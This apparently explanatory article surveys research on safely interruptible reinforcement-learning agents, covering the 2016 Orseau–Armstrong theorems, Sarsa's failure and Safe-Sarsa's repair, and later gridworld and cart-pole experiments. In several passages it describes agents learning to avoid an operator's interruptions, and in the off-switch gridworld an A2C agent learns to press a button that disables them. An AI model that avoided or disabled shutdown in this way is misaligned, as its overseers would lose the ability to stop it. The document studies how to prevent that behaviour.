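# How reinforcement-learning and multi-agent researchers received safe interruptibility

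## The 2016 result and the terms it uses

Safe interruptibility is a property of agents that learn by trial and error. A safely interruptible agent will still learn the behaviour that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again, even if people repeatedly stop or override it while it learns. Laurent Orseau, of Google DeepMind, and Stuart Armstrong, of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, introduced the idea in 2016. *Safely Interruptible Agents* defines it formally and shows which of a handful of learning algorithms meet the definition. Orseau and Armstrong presented the work that June at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI), a general machine-learning meeting (Future of Humanity Institute, 2016).

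"Safely Interruptible Agents" had two possible audiences. The worry behind it, that a capable machine might resist being shut down, was at the time held by a small group of researchers working on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. But its theorems are about Q-learning and Sarsa, two algorithms that any student of reinforcement learning meets early, and they are convergence theorems of a kind the field had been proving since the 1990s. So the idea could have entered mainstream reinforcement learning as one more property to establish for each new algorithm, or it could have stayed with alignment researchers. Which outcome was more likely depends partly on what the definition of safe interruptibility requires, and explaining that takes a few terms.

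### Agents, rewards and values

In reinforcement learning, an agent (a program, or a robot that a program controls) acts in an environment one step at a time. At each step it observes the current state, chooses an action, and receives a numerical reward and the next state. It chooses actions according to its policy π, where π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s. The agent's aim is to find a policy that maximizes the expected sum of rewards (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*). Later rewards usually count for less because a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 multiplies each reward once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 ten steps away is worth about 0.35 now.

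The usual model of the environment is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of states, actions, rewards, and the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. The agent normally doesn't know the probabilities at the start and has to learn from experience.

Many algorithms do this by estimating Q-values. Q(s, a) is the discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows some given policy from then on. An agent that had the correct Q-values for the best policy would have an easy life, since it would only need to pick the action with the highest value in each state (researchers call this acting greedily). In the simplest case it keeps a table with one estimate for each pair of state and action, and corrects one entry after each step. Suppose it took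 action a in state s, received reward r and arrived in state s′. The two algorithms make the correction like this:

| Q-learning | Sarsa |
|---|---|
| $Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{b} Q(s',b)\,]$ | $Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma\, Q(s',a')\,]$ |

Here α is the learning rate, which sets how far new evidence moves the old estimate, and a′ is the action the agent actually takes in the next state, s′. The two updates differ only in that Q-learning uses the value of the best action available in s′, while Sarsa uses the value of a′.

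For example, suppose the old estimate is 4, the reward is 1, γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5, and the next state offers two actions with estimated values of 10 and 2. If the agent takes the worse action, Q-learning still uses the value of the better one and raises the estimate to 7, while Sarsa uses the value of the action taken and lowers the estimate to 3.4.

This is the difference between off-policy and on-policy learning. An off-policy method such as Q-learning can learn the value of one policy from actions chosen by another source, which Murphy says can include human demonstrations. An on-policy method such as Sarsa learns the value of the policy it acts by, including any random moves. A course at McGill University (2026) reproduces an example from Sutton and Barto's standard textbook in which an agent crosses a grid beside a cliff, losing 1 point for every step and 100 for a fall. Q-learning learns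 the shortest route, along the edge, but the agent sometimes falls because it still makes random moves. Sarsa includes those moves in its estimates and learns a longer route, away from the edge.

The agent makes random moves because, if it always took the action it currently rates best, it might never discover a better one. A common approach, the ε-greedy policy, picks a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise acts greedily, taking the action rated best. The proofs that Q-learning and Sarsa reach the best policy assume infinite exploration, meaning that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. For Sarsa's table of values to become optimal, and for either agent's behaviour to do so, ε must also shrink to zero, so that the policy becomes greedy in the limit.

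### The warehouse robot

Orseau and Armstrong introduce their problem with a robot that can either stay in a warehouse and sort boxes or go outside and carry boxes in. Carrying is more important, so the robot's designers give it a larger reward. But it often rains, and on half of the robot's trips outside a person has to rush out, shut it down and carry it back in. The robot earns nothing while it is shut down, so going outside is worth less to it than its designers intended, and it has more reason to stay in and sort.

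Orseau and Armstrong assume throughout that the designer has specified the rewards correctly, which separates their problem from the better-known one of rewards that fail to capture what people want. The robot's bias doesn't require any goal of escaping control. It arises because the robot has accurately learned what tends to happen outdoors, including the interventions, which its designers regard as external to the task. A more capable learner with the same bias could learn to disable the button.

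Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting the interrupted stretches from the robot's experience is likely to introduce a bias of its own. If the robot were shut down only in the rain, for instance, the remaining record would contain too little rain. Armstrong (2010) had earlier proposed, in *Utility indifference*, adjusting an agent's utility function, the measure of what it values, so that it expects to do equally well whether or not some event such as its own destruction takes place. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, including Armstrong (2015), applied this method to a shutdown button. They found that it gave the agent no reason to build working shutdown into the machines it made, and sometimes gave it a reason to get its own button pressed.

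### Interruption as an imposed policy

Compensation works on what the agent values. The 2016 proposal leaves the rewards alone and changes, for a while, what the agent does. An interruption scheme has three parts:

- An initiation function I, which looks at the situation and returns a number between 0 and 1 for whether an interruption is due. It might respond to an operator's remote control, or detect automatically that a robot is on the verge of a cliff. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as a stop button: I is 1 when someone has pushed it and 0 when it is released.
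- A sequence of probabilities θ, one for each time step, which caps how often a due interruption takes effect.
- An interruption policy, πᴵᴺᵀ, which governs the agent's actions during the interruption. It may step back from the cliff, or just stop all motion.

The policy that the agent follows the rest of the time is its base policy. The interruption operator, INT, blends the two. For an MDP it reads:

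$$\mathrm{INT}^{\theta}(\pi)(a\mid s) \;=\; \theta_t\, I(s)\,\pi^{\mathrm{INT}}(a\mid s) \;+\; \bigl(1-\theta_t\, I(s)\bigr)\,\pi(a\mid s)$$

At each step, the agent follows the interruption policy with probability θ·I and its base policy otherwise.

Describing the shutdown as something that happens to the robot would make it part of the task, and a good learner would learn it. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a set of small test environments that Orseau helped to design, includes one that works this way. The agent must pass through a corridor cell that, half the time, freezes it until the episode ends, so that it loses one point per step and misses a goal worth 50. A button elsewhere on the grid switches the freezing off, and the detour to reach it increases the agent's expected reward. An agent that maximizes its reward will therefore press the button, and there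 is no error in its learning to correct.

If the interruption is a policy, the environment does not change. Going outside leads to the same states with the same probabilities and rewards, but the agent goes outside less often because something else chooses its actions part of the time. As Orseau and Armstrong put it, it looks to the learning algorithm as if the agent had decided by itself to behave differently. The best policy for the original task is still the best policy for the environment the agent experiences, so there is at least a fixed policy for it to learn.

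This definition has a limitation that is easy to miss in the warehouse example. An interruption policy can only choose among the agent's own actions. An operator who takes the controls and drives the robot indoors therefore fits the definition, but strictly speaking a person who carries it indoors does not, because being carried is not one of the robot's actions. Leike and colleagues make the same distinction when they note that the 2016 solution relies on overriding the agent's action, whereas their own corridor holds the agent in place.

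The sequence θ gives the probability that pressing the button works, not how often people press it, and Orseau and Armstrong place it inside the agent. If an operator always intervened in some state and every press worked, the agent would never try its other actions there, and infinite exploration would fail. The button therefore has to fail sometimes, but less and less often as θ rises towards 1. One schedule they prove sufficient is θ = 1 − c′/√n, where n counts the agent's visits to the state and 0 < c′ ≤ 1, provided ε shrinks at a matching rate. With c′ = 1, a press has a one in ten chance of failing after 100 visits and a one in a hundred chance after 10,000.

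That would be a poor emergency stop. A designer can choose a much smaller c′, but exploration then slows wherever people keep interrupting. The schedule allows for an operator who tries to interrupt at every opportunity. El Mhamdi and colleagues, who use the same type of schedule, remark that real operators are unlikely to do that, so a faster rate may work.

### What the definition requires

One might want an interrupted agent to learn either of two policies. The first earns the most reward given that the interruptions will continue. Learning it would ordinarily count as success in reinforcement learning, and it keeps the warehouse robot indoors. The second would earn the most reward if the agent were never interrupted again. Safe interruptibility requires the second, even though an operator who still has the button will probably use it. The robot should keep going out into the rain, and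 people should keep fetching it. The robot gives up reward this way, but the designers accept the loss because they never meant it to plan around interruptions.

To make this exact, Orseau and Armstrong let the interrupted agent run and build up a history. At each time t they then compare two continuations from the point it has reached, both free of interruptions: the value V*ₜ of following the best policy from there on, and the value Vₜ of following the agent's own base policy. A base policy is safely interruptible if, for every initiation function and every interruption policy, there is some sequence θ rising to 1 under which the gap closes:

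$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\,\bigl(V^{*}_t - V_t\bigr) = 0 \quad \text{with probability 1}$$

This is the strong form. The weak form requires only that the running average of the gap go to zero, so lapses can continue indefinitely if they become rare enough. Both continuations start from the same history because the definition is meant to cover environments more general than MDPs, where an agent can do irreversible damage. Comparing an agent that has already done such damage with an ideal one that never did would make little sense.

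The definition must hold whatever the operator does, including interrupting at the worst moments with the worst possible instructions. But it only concerns the agent's behavior in the limit, so it doesn't bound how long the bias takes to fade. An agent that avoided its operator for the first million steps could still satisfy it.

Orseau and Armstrong also point out an easy way to comply, which is to train the agent without interruptions until it has found the best policy, stop the learning, and only then connect the button. Interruptions cannot bias the policy because it no longer changes. But they were interested in an agent that keeps learning, perhaps because its surroundings keep changing, while people interrupt it.

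### The theorems

Their results cover six policies and algorithms.

| Policy or algorithm | Environments | Safely interruptible? |
|---|---|---|
| The best policy for the task, already known | Any one given environment | Yes, strong form |
| The best policy given continuing interruptions | MDPs | Not in general, even in the weak form |
| Q-learning | Finite MDPs | Yes, strong form |
| Sarsa | Finite MDPs | No, not even in the weak form |
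| Safe-Sarsa, a modified Sarsa | Finite MDPs | Yes, strong form |
| An uncomputable universal agent | All deterministic computable environments | Yes, weak form |

The positive results for Q-learning and Safe-Sarsa depend on the usual convergence assumptions, namely that every state is reachable from every other, rewards stay within fixed bounds, and the learning rates shrink neither too fast nor too slowly. They also require that exploration remain infinite under the interruptions, which the θ schedule is meant to ensure, and that the base policy become greedy in the limit.

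Sarsa fails because it learns the value of the policy it acts by, and under interruption that is the blended policy, button included. The repair is one substitution in the update. Where Sarsa uses a′, the action the agent really takes next, Safe-Sarsa uses an action drawn from the base policy at the next state, whether or not the agent goes on to take it:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma\, Q(s',\tilde a)\,], \qquad \tilde a \sim \pi(\cdot\mid s')$$

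The operator can then drive the robot wherever he likes, and the table still records what the robot's own policy would have been worth.

Some writers on advanced AI had argued that a superintelligent agent would resist shutdown because being shut down would lower its expected reward. Orseau and Armstrong wanted a universal agent that would serve as a counter-example, and they chose one that Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter had defined in 2011. This agent keeps a list of all the deterministic environments a computer could simulate, acts optimally for the first one consistent with everything it has seen, and occasionally explores at random for a while. They chose it over the obvious candidate, Hutter's idealized agent AIXI, which weighs every computable hypothesis about its environment and plans accordingly, because AIXI does not reliably approach the best behaviour without extra exploration,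 even when nobody interrupts it.

Orseau and Armstrong made the exploration bursts more frequent, which allowed θ to rise faster. After a million steps the button works about 93 per cent of the time, compared with about 62 per cent at the original exploration rate. The theorem is a counter-example to the claim that any sufficiently intelligent agent must resist interruption. It is much less useful as a guide to building an interruptible agent, because no computer can run the agent it describes, the guarantee holds only on average and in the limit, and it covers only deterministic environments.

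### What Orseau and Armstrong left open

"Safely Interruptible Agents" closes with three problems. One is whether all algorithms can be made safely interruptible as easily as Sarsa. The paper singles out policy-search methods, which adjust the policy directly and need not keep a table of Q-values, so there may be no update to repair as Safe-Sarsa does. Another problem is whether θ can approach 1 faster without losing the guarantee of convergence. This is the most practical of the three, since θ determines how often the button fails.

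The last concerns interruptions that the agent can predict, such as an hour-long shutdown at two o'clock every night, or one announced in advance. People would want the agent to prepare for these, not just be indifferent to them. A robot that knows it will stop at two should put down what it is carrying five minutes earlier. But a safely interruptible agent behaves as though no interruption will ever come, so it has no reason to prepare. Orseau and Armstrong thought that scheduled interruptions might need a completely different solution.

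## Why off-policy learning ignores interruptions, and how much of the proof was new

Q-learning satisfies the 2016 definition of safe interruptibility without any change to the algorithm. Orseau and Armstrong prove this in a few sentences because other researchers had done most of the work years earlier. Their argument does not apply in every case.

### The argument

The argument starts from the fact that an imposed policy leaves the environment unchanged. If an operator makes the robot turn back at the warehouse door, the robot learns accurately what turning back leads to, and it learns nothing false about going outside.

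Q-learning can use such experience without distortion. The agent's action determines which table entry it corrects, but its next action doesn't affect the correction. The target, r + γ max Q(s′, b), uses the highest estimated value among the actions available in s′, even if an operator makes the agent take a different one. In *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000) divide a learning algorithm into a learning policy, which chooses the actions, and an update rule, which revises the estimates. In an off-policy algorithm the two need not be related, and interruptions alter only the learning policy.

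Still, a wrong entry in the Q-table stays wrong if the agent never updates it, so the agent must try every action in every state infinitely often despite the interruptions. Singh and colleagues point out that Q-learning requires little else of the learning policy to converge.

The remaining conditions are the usual ones for convergence. The agent must be able to get from any state to any other, a requirement that is hard to drop. Nanda and Chen (2025), in *A Minimal-Assumption Analysis of Q-Learning with Time-Varying Policies*, construct a case in which the agent cannot keep returning to some states, and the values of those states never become correct. The learning rates for each entry must also add up to infinity, while their squares add up to a finite number, as with a rate of 1/n on the nth correction. The rates are then large enough in total to overcome a bad starting estimate, but shrink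 quickly enough for random noise to average out.

The conclusion follows from one line of algebra. Let Q* be the correct table for the best uninterrupted policy. On average, the target misses Q*(s, a) by

$$\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Bigl[\max_b Q(s',b)-\max_b Q^{*}(s',b)\Bigr]$$

If no entry in the table is off by more than D, the highest value in s′ can't be off by more than D either, so the targets are off by at most γD on average. With γ = 0.9, a table whose worst error is 10 produces targets that are off by at most 9 on average. The targets get more accurate with each round of corrections, and all the errors shrink to zero as long as every entry keeps receiving corrections.

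The policy doesn't appear in that expression. The average is over the next states that the environment produces after a in s, which the operator doesn't influence. The table therefore approaches Q* with or without interruptions. The base policy becomes greedy as ε shrinks, so it approaches the best uninterrupted policy, as the definition requires. El Mhamdi and colleagues conclude that off-policy algorithms in general are good candidates for safe interruptibility. The proof relies on a table, though, where correcting one entry doesn't change the others, whereas correcting a neural network's estimate for one state and action can change its estimates for others.

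### A two-state example

Orseau and Armstrong use an environment with two states and a discount factor of 0.5 to show how an agent can learn to avoid interruptions.

| State | Action a | Action b |
|---|---|---|
| s₁ | Reward 1, and the agent moves to s₂ | Reward 0.9, and the agent stays in s₁ |
| s₂ | Reward 1 | Reward 0; an interruption forces this action with probability θ |

Without interruptions the agent should always take a. It then earns 1 at every step, which is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. If it always took b in s₁ instead, it would earn 0.9 at every step, worth 1.8.

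Now let θ be 0.5. An agent that keeps choosing a earns 1 on its first step and moves to s₂, where the interruption leaves it with nothing half the time. Its second step is therefore worth 0.5 on average, or 0.25 after discounting. Even if the agent earned the full reward on every later step, those steps would add only another 0.5, for a total of 1.75. The true value is lower, since the operator will interrupt again. So an agent that maximizes reward given the interruptions will take b for 1.8 and never enter s₂, which means the operator never gets a chance to interrupt it.

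By the same arithmetic, the agent does better by avoiding s₂ whenever θ is above 0.4, and the definition requires θ to approach 1. The agent then falls 0.2 short of the uninterrupted optimum at every step. The average shortfall never approaches zero, so this agent fails the weak form of safe interruptibility as well as the strong one.

### What Sarsa does, and the repair

Suppose that each algorithm starts with the correct table for the uninterrupted task. In s₁, action a has a value of 2 and action b a value of 1.9. (The second figure is 1.9 and not 1.8 because a Q-value assumes that the agent takes the best actions afterwards.) In s₂ the values are 2 for a and 1 for b. The agent takes a in s₁, arrives in s₂, and the operator forces it to take b. The algorithms now correct their estimate for taking a in s₁ as follows:

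| Algorithm | Value it uses for s₂ | Target for taking a in s₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 2, the value of the best action | 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 |
| Sarsa | 1, the value of the forced action | 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 |
| Safe-Sarsa | The value of an action drawn from the base policy, usually 2 | Usually 2 |

If the operator forces b on half the visits, Sarsa's targets average about 1.75, so its estimate for a falls below 1.9 and the agent starts to prefer b. The estimate for b then falls towards 1.8, because the agent no longer expects to do anything better afterwards, but the estimate for a stays lower, so Sarsa ends up avoiding s₂.

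Sarsa correctly estimates the values of the interrupted policy. Orseau and Armstrong show that its errors relative to those values still shrink by a factor of γ, apart from a disturbance that dies away along with ε. Singh and colleagues had proved in 2000 that Sarsa reaches the optimal values if the policy it acts by becomes greedy in the limit. Their theorem doesn't apply in a state where people keep interrupting, because θ approaches 1 and the policy the agent acts by approaches the interruption policy instead.

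The operator does not affect Safe-Sarsa's target, and the estimates converge to the same values as those of an uninterrupted Sarsa agent. The agent's own random moves still affect the target. On the cliff grid with constant ε, Safe-Sarsa should learn to keep its distance from the edge, as ordinary Sarsa does, but what it learns should not depend on whether an operator pulls it back.

Safe-Sarsa is therefore no longer on-policy in the usual sense. The theorem shows that a small change can make Sarsa off-policy, not that on-policy learning can coexist with interruptions.

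### How quickly the button can become reliable

Infinite exploration requires that the button sometimes fail. Suppose the operator presses the button every time the agent visits a certain state, and neither the interruption policy nor the agent's current preference selects a certain action there. The agent takes that action only if the press fails and random exploration picks it. With m actions, the probability of this is (1 − θ)ε/m on each visit. For the agent to take the action infinitely often, these probabilities must add up to infinity over its visits to the state.

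The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, although very slowly. Singh and colleagues had used this fact to show that, for agents without a button, ε can shrink in proportion to 1/n, where n counts the visits to a state. Orseau and Armstrong make ε and the button's failure rate each shrink in proportion to 1/√n, so their product is again proportional to 1/n.

The proof doesn't require an even split. If ε shrank only as 1/n^0.1, the failure rate could fall as 1/n^0.9. After 10,000 visits, a press would fail about once in 4,000 times instead of once in 100. But the agent would explore at random about 40 per cent of the time when it had control, compared with 1 per cent under the even split. So Orseau and Armstrong's own argument gives a partial answer to their open question about a faster θ, but the agent would take much longer to settle down.

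They also offer a schedule that doesn't need a separate count for every state. It sets θ = 1 − c′/log t and ε = c/log t, where t is the total number of steps so far and log is the natural logarithm. The table gives the probability that a press works.

| Steps so far | c′ = 1 | c′ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 85.5% | 98.6% |
| 1,000,000 | 92.8% | 99.3% |

With c′ = 1, a thousandfold increase in experience only halves the failure rate. The agent would need about 10⁴³ steps to reduce it to 1 per cent.

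The logarithm is there because the agent may have to cross several states to reach the one it needs to explore, and people may interrupt it in each of them. To cross k states by luck, it needs k interruptions to fail and k suitable random moves in a row, which has a probability of the order of (1/log t) raised to the power 2k. The sum of these probabilities over time grows without limit for any k. With a power of t in place of log t, the sum would stay finite once k was large enough.

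### What a guarantee in the limit leaves out

A sum can be infinite and still grow too slowly to be useful. Under the even split, with both constants at 1 and two actions, the operator's interruptions leave the agent about four tries of the neglected action in its first thousand visits to the state, and about seven in its first million. The theorem guarantees that the agent's estimate of that action's value will eventually be right, but seven samples may still leave it far off.

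Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, describe early reinforcement-learning theory as mostly of this kind. It let the number of samples go to infinity while everything else stayed fixed, and so gave limited guidance on how much data an algorithm needs. More recent work bounds the number of samples. For Q-learning with a table and a fixed behaviour policy, Chen and colleagues give a bound on the number of steps the agent needs to bring every entry within δ of its correct value. Leaving out logarithmic factors, it is of the order of

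$$\frac{1}{\mu_{\min}(1-\gamma)^4\delta^2}+\frac{t_{\mathrm{mix}}}{\mu_{\min}(1-\gamma)}$$

Here μ_min is the long-run fraction of steps that the agent spends on the state-action pair it visits least, and t_mix is roughly how long the starting point continues to affect which pairs the agent is likely to visit.

The bound suggests how much interruptions can slow learning, although it wasn't designed for them. Suppose θ and ε are constant and the least-visited pair lies in a state where the operator always presses the button. If the agent reaches this state as often as before, a button that works 99 times in 100 cuts μ_min by a factor of 100 and makes the first term 100 times as large. This increase probably isn't just a weakness of the proof, because Chen and colleagues cite a lower bound for Q-learning that matches the first term, which dominates when δ is small.

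The interruptibility theorem needs θ and ε to keep changing, which makes the analysis harder. *Finite-Time Analysis of Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation and Q-Learning* (2020) notes that one of its assumptions allows an exploratory policy that changes over time, although its bound for Q-learning assumes a policy with a stationary distribution. Nanda and Chen let the policy change along with the estimates. Their agent mixes uniformly random choices with a softmax, a rule that favours actions with higher values without always picking the highest. The bound grows with at least the sixth power of 1/λ, where λ is the minimum probability that the random choices guarantee to every action. If interruptions entered the bound in the same way, the 99 per cent button would multiply it by a factor of 10¹², though this probably reflects the proof technique more than the behaviour of any actual robot.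 Nanda and Chen add that, to their knowledge, nobody had yet produced a finite-time analysis for the ε-greedy policy, which Orseau and Armstrong use.

No finite-sample or regret version of the interruptibility theorem has turned up, though either may exist under another name. A regret version would bound the total reward an agent loses while it learns. Measuring regret from the rewards the agent actually collects would count losses caused by interruptions, which the agent is supposed to accept. A better measure would sum the gap that the 2016 definition requires to shrink to zero. In the two-state example, the agent that avoids s₂ would then accumulate a regret of 0.2 per step indefinitely.

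The theorem is also somewhat at odds with its motivation. Orseau and Armstrong set aside the option of connecting the button after training because they were interested in agents that keep learning. Yet the theorem assumes a fixed environment and requires both the learning rates and ε to shrink to zero. Singh and colleagues had warned that agents become less able to adapt as their exploration decays. An agent that fits the theorem therefore gradually stops adapting, so connecting its button after training would be a reasonable alternative.

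### What was already known

Christopher Watkins and Peter Dayan proved in 1992 that Q-learning converges. *On the Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Dynamic Programming Algorithms* (Jaakkola, Jordan and Singh, 1993) gave a simpler proof that treated Q-learning as a form of stochastic approximation, in which repeated noisy corrections lead towards an answer. Orseau and Armstrong cite the 1994 journal version for the result that the Q-values converge if exploration is infinite. To prove the interruptibility theorem from that result, they needed only to check that an interrupted agent can explore infinitely, which they did by adapting a proof from the appendix of the 2000 paper.

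The 2000 paper also contains a forerunner of the two-state example. Singh and colleagues describe a three-state environment in which one action is penalized. With a discount factor of 0.9, going right from the middle state is better than going left, by 75.8 to 74.9. If the agent has to take exploratory actions half the time, it will sometimes take the penalized action by accident, and going left becomes better, by 58.8 to 58.6. The 2016 example is essentially the same, with an operator in place of the random exploration. Singh and colleagues trace the idea to earlier writers, including John (1994) in *When the Best Move Isn't Optimal*.

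They also proved that Sarsa, when used with a family of policies that choose actions by rank and never stop exploring, converges to the best policy available to an agent that must keep exploring. Orseau and Armstrong's best policy given continuing interruptions is closely related to this one.

But the same behaviour is an advantage in one paper and a problem in the other. Singh and colleagues imagine a robot in a dangerous place, and say on-policy learning helps because the robot will tend to avoid areas where a random move could hurt it. Orseau and Armstrong want the robot to disregard the moves that the operator imposes, because avoiding them means avoiding the operator. The mathematics doesn't determine which disturbances an agent should plan around.

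The definition of safe interruptibility was new, and it required distinguishing the policy an agent acts by from its base policy, which the older theorems didn't do. Those theorems concern whether the policy the agent acts by becomes optimal. An interrupted agent's policy generally won't, so Orseau and Armstrong assess the base policy instead and divide the older convergence conditions between the two. They acknowledge that their interruption scheme resembles the options framework of 1999, in which an agent hands control to a sub-policy for a while.

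The paper that defined safe interruptibility also contained the Sarsa results. Its proofs that Sarsa lacks this property and that Safe-Sarsa has it both reuse a convergence lemma from the 1990s, which Singh and colleagues had extended to allow for a disturbance that shrinks to zero.

The theorem about computable environments needed the most new mathematics. Instead of correcting a table, its agent discards any model of the world that its observations contradict. An observation contradicts a model no matter who chose the preceding action, so interruptions do no direct damage here either. But they could keep the agent from ever exploring freely for long enough to expose a misleading model. Orseau and Armstrong show that a stretch of free exploration of some fixed length is always enough, and that with their schedules such stretches keep occurring, however rare they become. They took three lemmas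 from Lattimore and Hutter's 2011 paper and corrected a small mistake in one, but the argument that the agent still explores enough despite interruptions is their own.

A specialist in convergence proofs would therefore have found the Q-learning theorem little more than an exercise, but Orseau and Armstrong supplied a reason to prove it.

### When a person carries the robot

The argument depends on interruptions not changing the consequences of an action, but a person who carries the robot indoors does change them. Orseau and Armstrong's own diagram of the warehouse story shows this person changing the task, although their formal model leaves the case out.

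The difference matters even for Q-learning. Suppose that in s₂ the robot chooses a, as it should, but half the time a person picks it up before it gets any reward. In the robot's data, a in s₂ gives a reward of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. Its value there can't be more than 0.5 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5, so taking a in s₁ is worth at most 1 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.75. Staying in s₁ with b is worth at least 1.8, so Q-learning avoids s₂, just as Sarsa did. Its update depends on what happened after the last action, even though it doesn't depend on who chooses the next one. Q-learning fails in the frozen corridor in *AI Safety Gridworlds* for the same reason.

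Physical interruption also puts infinite exploration at risk. The cap θ is part of the agent's software, so it can make a button sometimes fail, but it can't stop someone from picking up the robot. If someone does that every time the robot goes outside, the robot will never learn what an uninterrupted trip is worth.

Engineers could avoid some of this by changing how they record events. If the operator presses a button that forces the robot to stop before carrying it indoors, the log can attribute the trip to the action "stop". The robot's estimate of the value of fetching boxes then stays correct, but its estimate of the value of stopping is wrong. A robot that had some reason to be indoors might learn to stop in the rain and wait to be carried in, and Orseau and Armstrong wanted to prevent agents from seeking interruptions as well as from avoiding them.

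A cleaner solution would treat lifting the robot as an extra action that only people can take, and exclude it when the robot looks for its best option. The robot's own actions would keep their true consequences, provided that it always received a signal when a person intervened. People would also have to base their decisions to intervene on things the robot can observe. If they come out only when it rains, and the robot has no rain sensor, its undisturbed trips will all be in dry weather, and it will overestimate the value of going outside.

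## Extensions to policy gradients, deep networks and modified actions

The proof that Q-learning is safely interruptible assumes that the agent stores its Q-values in a table, which few practical agents do. Many use neural networks instead, and many popular algorithms adjust the policy directly rather than choosing actions by their Q-values. Starting in 2017, a few researchers checked whether off-policy agents using these methods still ignore interruptions, and whether on-policy agents still learn to avoid them. The results depended heavily on which action the software records when somebody overrides the agent.

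### A cart and a pole

In early 2017, Richard Möhn's *(Non-)Interruptibility of Sarsa(λ) and Q-Learning* described an informal test on cart-pole, a standard exercise in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole on it. Möhn compared Q-learning with Sarsa(λ), a version of Sarsa that also passes each correction back to recently visited states. Neither algorithm stored its values in a table. An interruption ended the episode whenever the cart moved more than 1.0 units right of centre. He reported that interruptions made Sarsa(λ) spend four to six times as many time steps on the left, and Q-learning two to three times as many.

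Stuart Armstrong then found a flaw in how Möhn counted steps. An uninterrupted cart can cross the line and come back, and Möhn had included the steps after its return. An interrupted cart has no such steps, so even a learner that interruptions didn't affect could have looked biased. Möhn, commenting as rmoehn, wrote that when he counted only the steps before the first crossing, it was no longer obvious that interruptions pushed the cart to the left. He marked the notebook as outdated.

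Its successor used ten times as much data and left Möhn with "more questions than answers". Sarsa(λ)'s average position was −0.06 without interruptions and −0.12 with them, while Q-learning's was −0.07 without and −0.16 with. Both averages moved left under interruption, Q-learning's slightly more, but the standard deviations were around 0.4 to 0.5, and the data contained sudden jumps that he couldn't explain.

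Even a clear effect on Q-learning would not have contradicted the 2016 theorem, because ending the episode changes what moving right leads to. Carrying the robot indoors similarly changes what going outside leads to. Möhn listed the actual 2016 interruption scheme, with its changing θ and ε, among the things he wanted to try next.

### The off-switch grid

Leike and colleagues tested deep networks later that year in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, using the corridor whose interruption cell freezes the agent half the time. They imagined the corridor as part of a warehouse, where people often have to turn the robot off to keep it from colliding with other workers.

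*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) reuses the grid and lists 8 steps for the direct route and 12 for the detour to the button that disables the interruption. The agent gets 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 per step, so the detour always earns 38. The direct route earns 42 if the agent gets through and −100 if it stays frozen for the rest of a 100-step episode, for an average of −29. An agent that maximizes reward therefore has a strong reason to press the button.

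Leike and colleagues scored safety using only the episodes without an interruption, in which the direct route earns 4 more points. They acknowledged that this score only approximates the 2016 definition and could fail if an agent knew in advance whether it would be interrupted.

Leike and colleagues trained two agents, Rainbow and A2C. Rainbow is an off-policy method that combines Q-learning on a neural network with several later improvements. A2C is an on-policy method with an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates how much reward to expect. They trained each agent for a million steps with 20 random seeds and dropped the worst quarter of the runs because A2C was unstable. A2C learned to press the button and Rainbow didn't, which Leike and colleagues explained using Orseau and Armstrong's off-policy argument.

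But Rainbow behaved this way only after two adjustments. For one, Leike and colleagues had to change their implementation so that Rainbow learned from the action that was executed rather than the one it chose. When the interruption cell freezes the agent, the software replaces "left", which would take it along the corridor, with "up", which leaves it where it is. By learning from "up", the agent correctly learns that going up gets it nowhere, and its estimate for "left" stays intact. If it learned from "left" instead, it would find that "left" fails half the time, and the button would become worth pressing. The corridor would then act as a physical obstruction, which even Q-learning learns to avoid.

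The other adjustment Leike and colleagues made was to have Rainbow learn from one observed reward at a time, as basic Q-learning does. Rainbow normally adds up the rewards of several steps before adding its estimate of what follows, which can speed up learning. But an operator may have forced some of those later steps, so interruptions can affect the target. Using a single step avoids this problem, which they called partial on-policy behaviour. Rainbow in its usual form is therefore not fully off-policy, and the 2016 argument doesn't cover it.

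Another of their environments shows a disadvantage of ignoring interruptions. A flask of whisky worth 5 points is on the way to gold worth 50, and an agent that drinks the whisky then takes random actions 90 per cent of the time. Rainbow drinks it because it values the rest of the route as if it could still choose all its actions. When Leike and colleagues replaced Rainbow's update rule with Sarsa's, the agent learned to walk around the flask.

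The split between off-policy and on-policy agents thus remained when the agents used neural networks, at least in these experiments. The experiments are fairly weak evidence about deep learning in general, since both grids are small enough to learn with a table, without a neural network.

### Modified actions

Langlois and Everitt (2021) gave a more general account in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, published at AAAI, a large general conference on artificial intelligence. Everitt had helped design the gridworlds, and he and Langlois thanked Orseau for feedback, so the same circle of researchers was still doing the work.

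They add one component to an MDP, an action-selection function P_A, which gives the probability of each action actually being executed. The result is a modified-action MDP. The policy that the agent chooses is the virtual policy π, and the one that people observe is the empirical policy:

$$\dot{\pi}(a\mid s)=\mathcal{P}_A(a\mid \pi,s)$$

For interruptions, P_A is the operator INT from 2016, and the virtual policy is the base policy. P_A can also represent a rule that forbids certain actions, a worn-out motor, or the errors from compressing a network. Because it takes the whole policy as input, it can also represent a supervisor who examines the network's internals before letting the agent proceed.

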